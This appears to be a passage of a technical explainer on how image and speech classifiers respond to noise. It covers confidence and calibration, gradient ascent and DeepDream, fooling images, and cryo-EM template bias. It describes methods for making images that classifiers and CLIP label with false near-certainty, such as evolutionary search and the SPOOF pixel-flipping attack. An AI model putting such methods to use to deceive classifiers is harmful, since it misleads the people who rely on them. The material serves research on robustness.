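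The two MNIST results, 91 and 46 per cent, come from networks and noise that differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show why one network was more confident. The more confident network used a smooth activation function, which the ReLU theorem doesn't cover. The other was trained with a penalty on large weights, and Hein and colleagues note that this is known to reduce overconfidence.

A network can also learn to have low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues trained further networks on batches that were half noise, with equal probabilities for all categories as the target on the noise. Confidence on similar noise fell to the minimum, 10 per cent for ten categories and 1 per cent for 100, while the error on real images rose by less than one percentage point. But confidence didn't always fall on other unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs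 went only from 76.4 to 76.1 per cent.

### Results from larger networks

Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet networks on 100,000 photographs with increasing amounts of normally distributed noise. On clean photographs, most of the networks gave many answers with a confidence close to 1. As the noise grew, such high-confidence answers became less common in all five. The photographs were still present under the noise, so the experiment didn't test how the networks respond when there is no evidence at all.

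In another test, they replaced a growing share of pixels with black or white at random until nothing of the photograph was left. Four of the networks lost their high-confidence peak, as expected. NASNetAlarge, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, became less confident until about 60 per cent of the pixels had changed and then grew more confident again. On images made entirely of random black and white pixels, it was more confident overall than on the original photographs, and it always answered "window screen". A window screen is a fine mesh, so the texture of the noise may have been real evidence for that category.

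The ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested in 2023 mostly gave empty images low confidence. The researchers used sets of 400 synthetic images, including blank images and noise, and an image passed if it met the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of real ImageNet images. For a vision transformer, at most 0.5 per cent of images passed in each of seven sets they singled out. Two versions of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, rejected every single-coloured image but did badly on one synthetic pattern. The version trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet categories accepted 60.5 per cent of those images, and the version first trained on a larger collection accepted 13.5 per cent. Passing didn't require near-certainty, since the threshold in one comparison was a confidence of 38 per cent.

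A network's confidence can grow even when there is nothing to detect. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) describes networks trained on images of random pixels with labels unrelated to the pixels. As training went on, the networks gave more confident answers on new random images but disagreed more with each other about the labels. This shows that a confident answer doesn't prove the image contains evidence for it, but it doesn't show how ordinary classifiers would respond to noise, since they don't train on it.

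### Why noise often gets low confidence

Kang and colleagues propose that the trace weakens inside the network. In their account, a trained layer responds mainly to the few directions in which the features of training images vary. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so the next layer responds to them more weakly. This loss repeats from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output.

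The biases alone produce a low-confidence answer. When Kang and colleagues set the input to a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the best guess possible without seeing the image. For a classifier, this guess is the share of each label in the training data, so ten equally common categories would get 10 per cent each. Across eight data sets of images and text, the outputs generally moved closer to this guess as the inputs became less like the training data.

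The mechanism can also explain how a network gives all noise the same label without being confident about it. Suppose that the biases put the score of one of 1,000 categories 0.5 above the rest and the noise contributes almost nothing. The network then gives every noise image that label, but with a probability of only 0.16 per cent. The networks that gave a million noise images a single label in Borji and Lin's experiments may have had very low confidence, because label counts don't measure confidence.

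This result is compatible with the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size, where the biases can outweigh a weak response. In the theorem, the input can grow until even a weak response outweighs the biases.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, in which activations grew instead of shrinking. This happened in an MNIST network on adversarial examples, and in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces when the researchers added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The estimated ages rose with the noise, while blurring the photographs had the expected weakening effect. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was evidence for old age, much as it may have been for "window screen". A network's confidence on noise would then depend partly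 on whether the noise resembles a feature that the network uses.

### Temperature and calibration

The scale of the logits can also be changed after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

$$P_T(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 does the opposite. In the example with 1,000 categories, a temperature of 2 reduces a lead of 12.8 to 6.4 and the probability from 99.7 to 38 per cent, without changing the label.

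Engineers use this method to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. In a calibrated classifier, about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best match on labelled images held back from training, then apply it to every input.

Calibration describes an average over a particular collection of images, so it can fail when the collection changes. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 held-out photographs a confidence of 90 per cent and gets 90 right. If it also gives 100 noise images a confidence of 90 per cent, only 90 of the 200 answers are correct, and the accuracy at that confidence is 45 per cent. Testing on the held-out photographs could not reveal this problem, because none of them was noise.

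Changing the temperature can't solve the problem in general. If a noise image and a photograph produce the same logits, they receive the same confidence at every temperature. Noise has no correct category, so the appropriate answer from a closed list would be equal probabilities, but a temperature high enough to approach that would also erase the confidence on the photograph. Hein and colleagues point out that the ReLU theorem still applies after temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by T makes every lead grow T times more slowly, but still without limit.

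Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports how well two scores separated correct from incorrect answers on ImageNet photographs with added noise. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 85.2 per cent and the largest logit 84.3 per cent, so the absolute level of the scores gave no advantage on this task. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, softmax confidence reached only 55.4 per cent, barely better than guessing.

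## What happens when an image is changed step by step towards what the network detects?

Many networks classify unaltered noise with low confidence, but gradient ascent on the image can raise that confidence to near-certainty. This method adjusts the pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights.

### The algorithm

Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, write one step as

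$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha \nabla h(x_n)$$

Here x_n is the image after n steps, h is the activation or score to be raised, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇h(x_n) holds one number for each pixel value, namely the rate at which h would rise if that value alone increased. The full procedure is short:

1. Run the image through the network and record h.
2. Work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient for all pixels at once.
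3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, keeping pixel values in the valid range.
4. Repeat with the new image.

For the nine-pixel bar detector, the gradient is the template, so every step adds the same pattern. In a deep network, the gradient depends on which units are active, which changes with the image. Each step therefore needs a new gradient calculation, and the process ends at a local maximum near the starting image, where the score may not be the highest possible.

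### Raising a chosen category or whatever a layer already responds to

In their 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step to raise the network's score for "banana". They chose the target, so the noise did not have to resemble a banana at all. This alone didn't work very well, but it produced recognisable bananas once they also required the image to have some statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

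One can change an image to raise either the chosen category's logit or its probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that raising the logit produces better-looking images. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a softmax probability is often to lower the other categories' logits, which doesn't require more evidence for the chosen one. Olah et al. add that the probability may be harder to optimise.

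In DeepDream, the user picks a layer instead of a category, and each step strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in the image. Layers near the input produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produce parts of objects or whole animals.

Google's code for this, reposted as Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximises the overall size of the layer's activations by setting the gradient at the layer equal to the activations. A unit with twice the activation therefore gets a gradient twice as large.

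### Why a trace grows exponentially

A linear layer shows what this rule does. Let the layer have templates w_1, w_2 and so on, with activations a_i = w_i · x. The quantity to maximise is half the sum of the squared activations, and its gradient with respect to the image is a sum of templates, each weighted by its own activation:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

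A step of size η adds η times this sum to the image. If the templates are independent, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, the other templates in the sum have no effect on activation i. It changes only through its own template:

$$a_i^{\text{new}} = a_i + \eta\, a_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 = (1 + \eta \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, a_i$$

Each activation is thus multiplied by a constant factor at every step. If the factor is 1.1, an activation of 0.01 takes 49 steps to exceed 1. If the image is instead changed to raise a chosen category in the same layer, that category's activation rises by the same amount, η‖w_i‖², at every step, whether it starts at 0.01, at zero or below zero.

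Because each step multiplies the activation, an activation of exactly zero stays at zero, so in this simple case DeepDream can't create a feature that is completely absent from the image. For features that are present, the lengths of their templates soon matter more than their starting activations. Suppose that one feature's activation starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent a step, while another's starts at 0.001 and grows by 20 per cent because its template has twice the squared length. The second activation overtakes the first after 27 steps.

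### What the linear case leaves out

In a linear layer, a trace of −0.01 grows to −1.07 in 49 steps, because the objective squares values and so increases as they move away from zero in either direction. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input, so the same trace adds nothing to the objective and doesn't grow by itself.

Real templates also overlap. If two templates of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, strengthening the first feature also strengthens the second. With a step size of 0.1 and starting activations of 0.01 and zero, the activations reach about 4.8 and 4.7 after 49 steps, so the feature that was absent from the image becomes almost as strong as the one that was present. This may help explain hybrids such as the "Pig-Snail" and the "Dog-Fish" in Mordvintsev and colleagues' processed clouds.

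If the dot product is −0.5, strengthening one feature weakens the other. The second activation shrinks whenever the first is more than twice as large, and a ReLU sets it to zero when it would otherwise be negative. A small difference between two traces can then determine which one remains.

Google's code also normalises the size of each step, so activations no longer grow exponentially. Suppose the activations of a layer with independent templates of length 1 have a combined length of 1, and each step adds 0.1 to that length. All activations still grow in proportion, but an activation of 0.01 takes 990 steps to reach 1. The strong activations account for most of each step, so how fast a weak one grows depends on what else is in the image.

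### Why plain ascent produces noise

If the changes are not constrained, the score rises but the image usually looks like noise. Olah and colleagues found that fine, meaningless patterns dominated such images even when they tuned the step size carefully, although long runs also tended to show some of what the unit really detects.

One reason is that many images produce the same response. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and captions into lists of features and scores how well they match. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers of a small colour image to 512 features, so near any image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which small changes barely affect the features. Some of the images that match a caption look like the scene described, but far more show nothing recognisable, and the recognisable ones don't score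 higher.

The steps also don't remove noise that was there at the start. With a linear template, ascent adds the template to the image and leaves every other component unchanged.

The network's structure also adds regular patterns. Many convolutional networks move their templates across the image several pixels at a time, so the templates cover some pixels more often than their neighbours. Olah and colleagues show that this, together with pooling (which merges neighbouring activations), produces checkerboards in the gradient. They consider this an important part of the explanation for the patterns, but say the patterns are not fully understood.

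### How constraints make the result recognisable

Photographs have most of their contrast in broad areas and little in fine detail. The simplest constraint reproduces this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image after each step, but this also weakens real edges.

Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each step. This keeps a checkerboard of single pixels from building up if it raises the score only when it lines up with the network's grid. After a one-pixel shift, the gradient pushes the image towards the opposite checkerboard, and over many steps the two cancel. A blob 20 pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift, so it keeps growing. Small random rotations and changes of size work similarly. Olah and colleagues combined all three over 2,560 steps, with rotations of up to five degrees.

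Changing the image at several scales helps produce large shapes. The DeepDream procedure in *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) starts the ascent on a reduced copy of the image and continues at larger sizes. A feature that spans 50 pixels covers half of a 100-pixel copy and becomes a large shape when the copy is enlarged. Later rounds can then add detail to it.

Fort and Whitaker optimise all scales at once. They build the image as

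$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

where the components P_r range from a single coloured pixel to the full 224 by 224, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range. One value in a coarse component controls many pixels together, so its gradient is a weighted sum over all of them. Changes that agree across an area add up, and changes that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel.

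Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of their method. Ascent on the pixels alone gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts and noise and using three CLIP models together gave some structure but no coherent picture. When they also included the scale components, the method produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption, in 100 steps and without a trained image generator.

### How much of the visible object comes from the constraints

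Shifts, blurring and scale components contain no information about volcanoes or bananas, so the features that identify the category must come from the network. These techniques still affect how the object looks, and researchers often add further preferences. Fort and Whitaker increased the image's match to phrases such as "ray tracing" to improve the rendering. They also reduced its match to "Optical Character Recognition", because maximizing CLIP's score otherwise tends to produce an image with the requested words written in it.

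Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They started from plain grey and changed the image until its features in a chosen layer pointed in the same direction as those of a word such as "Jupiter". They also gave more weight to the centre of the image to encourage a single central object, so the presence of one object in the middle of the result is partly their choice.

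To check that the images showed more than a peculiarity of Gemma, they asked another model, GPT-5, to name the contents in one word. When given the type of concept as a hint, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70 per cent of the seasons and 30 per cent of the celebrations in images made from the first layer. The result for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess among the four would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. The grey square used as the starting image contained no animal, so the information about what an animal looks like came from Gemma.

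A trained generator supplies much more of the image. The ascent changes the input to this second network, which has learned to produce realistic images, so every result looks realistic. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study.

Soomro and colleagues measured the effect with recordings of 35 spoken commands. They changed random inputs until a classifier recognised a chosen command, then tested the changed inputs on a second classifier with the same design and training.

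| Method | Success on the original classifier | Success on both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the sound features | 96.8% | 7.6% |
| Ascent through a speech generator | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Most of what plain ascent added was evidence only for the classifier that had guided it. The generator made the evidence much more general, but it had learned from the same collection of recordings, so the results sounded like speech largely because of the generator. People still didn't find its results very clear. On a scale from 1 (completely unclear) to 5, their average rating exceeded 1.5 for 23 of the 35 commands, compared with one for plain ascent.

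### How the training data and the starting image shape the result

When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on pictures of animals to alter an image of clouds, animals filled the sky. A network trained on pictures of places produced architectural scenes even from pure noise. A network can amplify only features it has learned, and training on many pictures of animals teaches it many animal features that could weakly match part of a cloud.

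The result also depends on the starting image. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. These pairings make sense if, for example, a horizon already weakly activates features for things that stand on it. They can also reflect what happened to appear together in the training images, as when generated dumbbells had an arm attached.

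### Fooling images

The same kind of loop can produce images that mean nothing to people but that a classifier labels with near-certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called these fooling images. They made most of them with an evolutionary algorithm, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradient. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image so far for each category, makes a random change to one of them, and replaces the stored image in every category where the new version scores higher.

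Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores every pixel separately, starts from random noise and changes pixels independently. The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which calculates a colour from each pixel's position and tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped their algorithm would find recognisable pictures too.

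On a network trained on MNIST digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. The images looked nothing like handwritten digits. AlexNet, which has 1,000 ImageNet categories, was harder to fool. The direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories had an image with at least 99 per cent confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99 per cent confidence.

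Many of the CPPN images contained real evidence for their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the repetition had been adding to the score. The procedure rewarded only features that separate one category from the other 999, whether or not they formed a complete object.

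Whether a fooling image works on other networks indicates how general its evidence is. Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using CPPN images made for one network of each pair:

| Networks | Same label from both | Same label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| MNIST | 46.0% | 27.3% |

About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected by chance. The images therefore contained evidence that several networks detected, but the extreme confidence was mostly specific to the network that had guided the search. Averaging the confidence of three networks made the search harder, but 231 categories still had an image that scored at least 90 per cent after 4,000 generations.

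### Attempts to train the problem away

Nguyen and colleagues then added a category for fooling images and retrained the network. On MNIST, they repeated this cycle 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but each new network was still 99.99 per cent confident that newly evolved images were digits.

On ImageNet, training a new network with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence for newly evolved ones from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the new network had partly learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. It classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with CPPNs as fooling images.

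*SPOOF* repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also introduced a simpler attack of the same name. The attack starts from a black image, changes one colour value of a random pixel to a new random value, and keeps the change if the confidence in the target category rises. The table shows the median confidence over 1,000 target categories.

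| Attack | Trials per category | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| CPPN encoding | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN encoding | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The direct encoding thus did poorly in 2014 largely because the search stopped early. The transformer was the easiest network to fool by changing pixels, and SPOOF altered less than 4 per cent of the black canvas to make its images. The medians don't show some failures, since the mean confidence for SPOOF was only 75 per cent on AlexNet and 80 per cent on ResNet-50.

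Retraining with a fooling category gave mixed results. It lowered ResNet-50's median confidence on directly encoded images from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent, but SPOOF still exceeded 97 per cent on all three classifiers when given three times as many trials. The experiment retrained only the final layer, so it is a weaker test of retraining than the 2014 experiment. CPPN images still reached 84 per cent on the retrained AlexNet, compared with the 11.7 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues reported for a newly trained network.

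Models that match images with text have a related weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimised a single image to match the titles of ten famous paintings at once. CLIP's match scores can in principle reach 1, but the real paintings scored only 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. The optimised image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. Freiberger and colleagues link this to a gap between CLIP's features for images and text, which limits how well any ordinary picture can match its caption, although an image unlike any photograph can exceed that limit.

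Freiberger and colleagues found that similar models from 2022 and 2023 were also vulnerable, but none of these results establishes how resistant the latest models are. Wybitul and colleagues still needed constraints with Gemma 3, a 2025 model. They warn that without constraints, the optimisation can exploit quirks of one model and produce images that other models don't recognise.

### A network in which the loop produced digits

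In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) found a case in which the ascent produced recognisable images without a smoothness constraint. Their network compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, sets negative matches to zero, and raises the others to a power n before combining them. If two patterns match with strengths of 1 and 0.8, they contribute 1 and 0.64 at n = 2, so both matter, but at n = 30 the second contributes only about 0.001. The network learned features that many digits share when n was small, but most of its patterns became prototypes of individual digits when n was large.

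Krotov and Hopfield started from random noise and followed the gradient towards each of the ten digits. The networks with n = 2 or 3 produced unrecognisable speckle, as in the earlier work on fooling images, while those with n = 20 or 30 produced readable digits. All four networks had similar error rates on real digits, between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent, so test accuracy had not revealed this difference.

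The rubbish images made with n = 2 also failed to transfer to the networks with n = 20 or 30. Their own network gave them 98.5 per cent confidence, but these two gave them only about 10 per cent, the minimum for ten categories. The digits made with n = 30 received high confidence from all four networks.

The result shows that the loop need not produce noise-like images. Using higher powers in an ordinary network helped less. The experiments used small, fully connected networks on MNIST, and Krotov and Hopfield left convolutional versions for later work. They also searched only by following the gradient, so another method, such as an evolutionary one, might still find rubbish images at a large n.

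### What the loop proves about the original image

When someone chooses the target category, reaching it provides almost no information about the starting image. Krotov and Hopfield turned the same noise into ten different digits. On ViT-B/16, SPOOF reached all 1,000 target categories from the same black square. If the process can lead from one image to every category, reaching "goldfish" isn't evidence that the original contained anything like a goldfish.

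The number of steps gives some information about the evidence in the original image. The nine-pixel noise patch with a score of 5.3 passes a threshold of 12 after four steps. Its negative, with bright and dark pixels swapped, scores −5.3 and passes after ten, so evidence against a bar only delays the detection. But the difference in steps adds nothing to the two scores, which a single pass through the network had already given. In a deep network, the step count is even less reliable as a measure of the original evidence because it also depends on the step size, the constraints and how the network's response changes as the image is altered.

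Freiberger and colleagues' results show that the final score can be misleading. Before any optimisation, a random noise image scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the ten titles, about the same as a painting with the wrong title. With the caption "Random noise image" it scored 0.28, as high as several of the paintings did with their own titles. CLIP's scores for the unaltered image therefore gave no reason to report a painting, and CLIP identified the noise correctly when given a suitable caption.

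DeepDream's output depends more on the original image, because DeepDream amplifies existing responses. A pagoda on the horizon suggests that the photograph produced some response in related features, but overlapping templates can also activate features that did not respond to the photograph at all. Running the same number of steps on a null input, such as noise or plain grey, helps to separate these cases. If pagodas appear there too, the photograph contributed little to them.

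## How do searching and averaging produce a detection from noise alone?

Unlike gradient ascent, which alters the image, searching and averaging can produce a detection without changing any pixels, as when the average of high-scoring noise patches looked like a bar. Researchers have studied this effect closely in cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), where software routinely picks faint objects out of noisy images and averages them.

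### How cryo-electron microscopy finds molecules

Researchers use cryo-EM to determine the structure of proteins and other large molecules. They freeze the molecules in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam. The beam damages the molecules, so its dose must be very low, which makes the resulting image, called a micrograph, extremely noisy. TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis* explains that a single micrograph contains too little signal to show molecular detail, but combining images of many copies of the same molecule can show it. The molecule is the same in every copy, while the noise differs and tends to cancel out.

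The positions and orientations of the molecules are unknown at the start. The software first searches the micrographs for small patches that seem to contain a molecule, a step called particle picking. It then sorts the patches into classes that seem to show the same view, averages each class, and combines the views into a three-dimensional map. Many pickers use template matching, which compares every patch with pictures of an expected molecule and keeps those that score above a threshold.

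Some of the patches they keep contain only noise. *A large expert-curated cryo-EM image dataset for machine learning protein particle picking* warns that such false positives can make the three-dimensional reconstruction fail entirely. False positives can also lead to a reconstruction that looks successful but shows the template, and this error is harder to notice than a failed reconstruction.

### A worked example with one template

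*Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2026) analysed this bias and tested it on pure noise. One experiment used patches of 48 by 48 pixels and a threshold of 3.8. Calculating the effect for these settings and a single template takes four steps.

Let the template x have length 1, and let every pixel of a noise patch y be an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The score is the dot product of x and y, so it also has mean zero and standard deviation 1.

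1. **Selection.** The chance that a patch scores above 3.8 is Q(3.8) = 0.000072, or about 7 in 100,000.
2. **The average score of the selected patches.** For a threshold T this is φ(T)/Q(T), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At 3.8 it is 0.000292/0.0000723, or about 4.04.
3. **The similarity of one selected patch to the template.** A patch has 2,304 pixels. Its component along the template is about 4.04, and the other 2,303 components are ordinary noise with a combined length of about √2303 = 48. The correlation is therefore about 4.04/√(4.04² + 48²) = 0.08.
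4. **The similarity of the average.** Averaging M selected patches leaves the component along the template at 4.04 but divides the length of the remaining noise by √M. For 10,000 patches this length is 0.48, and the correlation is 4.04/√(4.04² + 0.48²) = 0.99.

| Selected patches averaged | Component along the template | Length of the remaining noise | Correlation with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
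| 1 | 4.04 | 48 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4.04 | 15.2 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 4.8 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 4.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Each selected patch would look like pure noise to a person, because a correlation of 0.08 with the template is too weak to notice. The average of 10,000 selected patches, however, is an almost perfect copy of the template. If the 10,000 patches were chosen at random instead, their average would typically have a component of about 0.01 along the template and a correlation of about 0.02 with it.

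Finding 10,000 such patches takes about 138 million candidates. A micrograph of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about four million positions for a patch of this size, so about 35 micrographs contain enough candidates, although neighbouring patches overlap and are not independent.

With one template, the selection doesn't have to be strict. If the picker kept every patch with a positive score, as in a simple classification image, the average of 10,000 patches would still correlate with the template at 0.86. A researcher who makes a classification image knows the input is noise, but a microscopist may believe the patches contain molecules.

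### The theorem for many templates

A molecule looks different from each side, so a picker normally uses a set of L templates, each showing the expected molecule from a different direction. In the selection rule that Balanov and colleagues analyse, the picker keeps patch y_i if its best match reaches the threshold:

$$\max_{\ell} \langle y_i, x_\ell \rangle \ge T$$

Here ⟨y_i, x_ℓ⟩ is the dot product of the patch and template ℓ, and every template has length 1. The rule doesn't record which template matched.

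The next stage has to sort the unlabelled patches by itself. It assumes that they belong to L groups, each scattered around its own centre in a normal distribution, and estimates the centres that make the patches most probable. This is a Gaussian mixture model. One might expect the centres to be close to zero when the input is pure noise. The theorem gives a different result:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty}\, \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{\hat\mu_{\pi(\ell)}}{T} = x_\ell$$

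N is the number of candidate patches, μ̂ is an estimated centre, and π matches the groups to the templates, because the order of the groups is arbitrary. With enough candidates and a high enough threshold, each estimated centre is close to one of the templates multiplied by T. The result holds for normally distributed white noise and for some other kinds of noise that favour no direction. The factor T appears because most selected patches score only slightly above the threshold. In the example, the average score was 4.04 for a threshold of 3.8.

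This result depends on a high threshold, unlike the calculation for a single template. If two templates have a dot product of zero, then at a threshold of 3.8 the average of the patches that match one template lies about 5.7 away from the average for the other. At a threshold of zero the distance is only about 1.1, which is similar to the spread of the noise, so the sorting stage can't reliably separate the two groups. Balanov and colleagues demonstrated this with portraits of ten physicists as templates and 100,000 selected noise patches of 50 by 50 pixels. The centres didn't match the portraits at low thresholds, but matched them more closely as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold therefore lets fewer noise patches through, but those that pass produce a better copy of the template.

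Real noise is often smoother than white noise because neighbouring pixels have similar values. For such noise, if it is normally distributed and has the same statistics everywhere, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\Sigma x_\ell}{x_\ell^{\top} \Sigma x_\ell}$$

where Σ is the table of covariances between the pixels of a patch. Multiplying by Σ strengthens the parts of the template that resemble common patterns in the noise and weakens the rest. In smooth noise, the result is a blurred template. A simulation with smooth noise agreed closely with this prediction.

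For a limited number of selected patches M, Balanov and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a centre is at most

$$C_1 \frac{d}{M} + \frac{C_2}{T^2}$$

where d is the number of pixels and C_1 and C_2 are constants. The first term corresponds to the leftover noise in the worked example, whose squared length was 2,304/10,000, or about 0.23. Small patches therefore need fewer samples to reproduce their template, which makes them more susceptible to the bias.

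### Structures recovered from pure noise

Balanov and colleagues also ran the experiment with RELION, a widely used cryo-EM program. They generated 1,000 micrographs of pure noise and used 20 templates of one molecule, seen from different directions, to pick 200,000 patches. They did this once for the ribosome of a malaria parasite and once for the enzyme beta-galactosidase. RELION then sorted the patches into 20 classes from a random start, without access to the templates. With 10,000 patches per class on average, as in the last row of the table above, the class averages closely resembled the templates.

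A second experiment used cryo-electron tomography, a related method that produces a three-dimensional image of the sample. The picker searched a volume of pure noise with 50 rotated copies of beta-galactosidase at a threshold of 3.5 and kept 20,000 cubes of 24 by 24 by 24 points. The reconstruction from these cubes had a correlation of 0.9 with the template. The formula from the worked example gives about 0.98 for a single template at these settings. Reconstruction is harder because it also requires estimating each cube's rotation.

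The theorem assumes that the template set and the reconstruction use exactly the same list of rotations. If the lists differ, the result may not equal the template, but in the experiments the two remained highly correlated.

Real micrographs usually contain some molecules, so Balanov and colleagues also placed 200 images of beta-galactosidase in each synthetic micrograph, under noise with 25 times the variance of the signal. At a threshold of 4, the picker returned about 350 patches per micrograph, so at least 150 were surplus. With ribosome templates, some class averages showed the enzyme and others looked like ribosomes. The three-dimensional map was a hybrid of the two, which is easy to recognise because the molecules look so different. Balanov and colleagues warn that a template only slightly different from the real molecule may be more dangerous, since its influence is harder to detect.

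### A neural network as the picker

Many laboratories pick particles with neural networks such as Topaz, a convolutional network. Balanov and colleagues applied the published pretrained version to micrographs of pure noise and collected 200,000 patches of 36 by 36 pixels, accepting any patch to which Topaz gave a probability of at least 0.25. The usual threshold is 0.5, but they note that users often lower it for very noisy data. The experiment does not show how many noise patches would pass at 0.5.

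The average of the patches Topaz picked had a faint circular feature in the centre, while patches picked at random from the same micrographs averaged to almost nothing. The network had therefore picked noise that looked slightly like a round particle, but the average didn't show any particular molecule.

In a further test, Balanov and colleagues divided the noise micrographs into two halves, picked 100,000 patches from each, and reconstructed a map from each half. Microscopists commonly compare two such maps, using a measure called Fourier shell correlation, to judge how much detail is reliable. The two maps agreed well when Topaz or, especially, template matching had picked the patches, but hardly at all when the patches were picked at random. The noise in the two halves was independent, but the same picker had introduced the same bias into both, so the result was reproducible even though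 the micrographs contained no molecule.

To see whether the training data could also produce the features of a specific molecule, Balanov and colleagues retrained two versions of Topaz, one on images of beta-galactosidase and the other on images of the ribosome, each with 20 synthetic micrographs containing 200 particles. They then applied both to micrographs containing only beta-galactosidase. The version trained on ribosomes led to class averages and a three-dimensional map with clear ribosome-like features.

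The table compares these results with the earlier ones for template matching. Resolution is the size of the finest detail that counts as reliable in the comparison, so smaller numbers are better.

| Picker | Molecule used for the templates or training | Correlation with the true structure | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching | Beta-galactosidase | 0.69 | 2.99 pixels |
| Template matching | Ribosome | 0.59 | 4.65 pixels |
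| Topaz | Beta-galactosidase | 0.24 | 6.84 pixels |
| Topaz | Ribosome | 0.08 | 17.08 pixels |

The map from Topaz's picks was poor even with the right training data, so the ribosome bias alone can't explain the low score with the wrong data. The visible ribosome features are better evidence for that bias, but they appeared in micrographs that contained real molecules. The test on pure noise had produced only a round blob.

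The theorem doesn't cover Topaz because it assumes that the score is a dot product with a fixed template. A network's score depends on the image in a more complicated way, and Balanov and colleagues leave a theory of neural pickers to future work. For Topaz, the evidence consists of these experiments on synthetic micrographs.

With any picker, if the choice depends on what the noise looks like, the selected patches no longer have the same statistics as the noise they came from, but their average may not reveal this. For example, a network might respond equally to a bright bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a bright one. It would then select each noise patch as readily as its negative, so the average would be zero even though every selected patch contained a trace of a bar. An average of zero is therefore weaker evidence that the selection did not depend on the noise when the picker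 is a neural network than when it is a single template.

### "Einstein from noise"

Aligning images of noise to a template and averaging them can also reproduce the template, even if nobody discards any images. In a demonstration published in 2009, Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of white noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein, and his portrait appeared in the average. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reproduces the demonstration.

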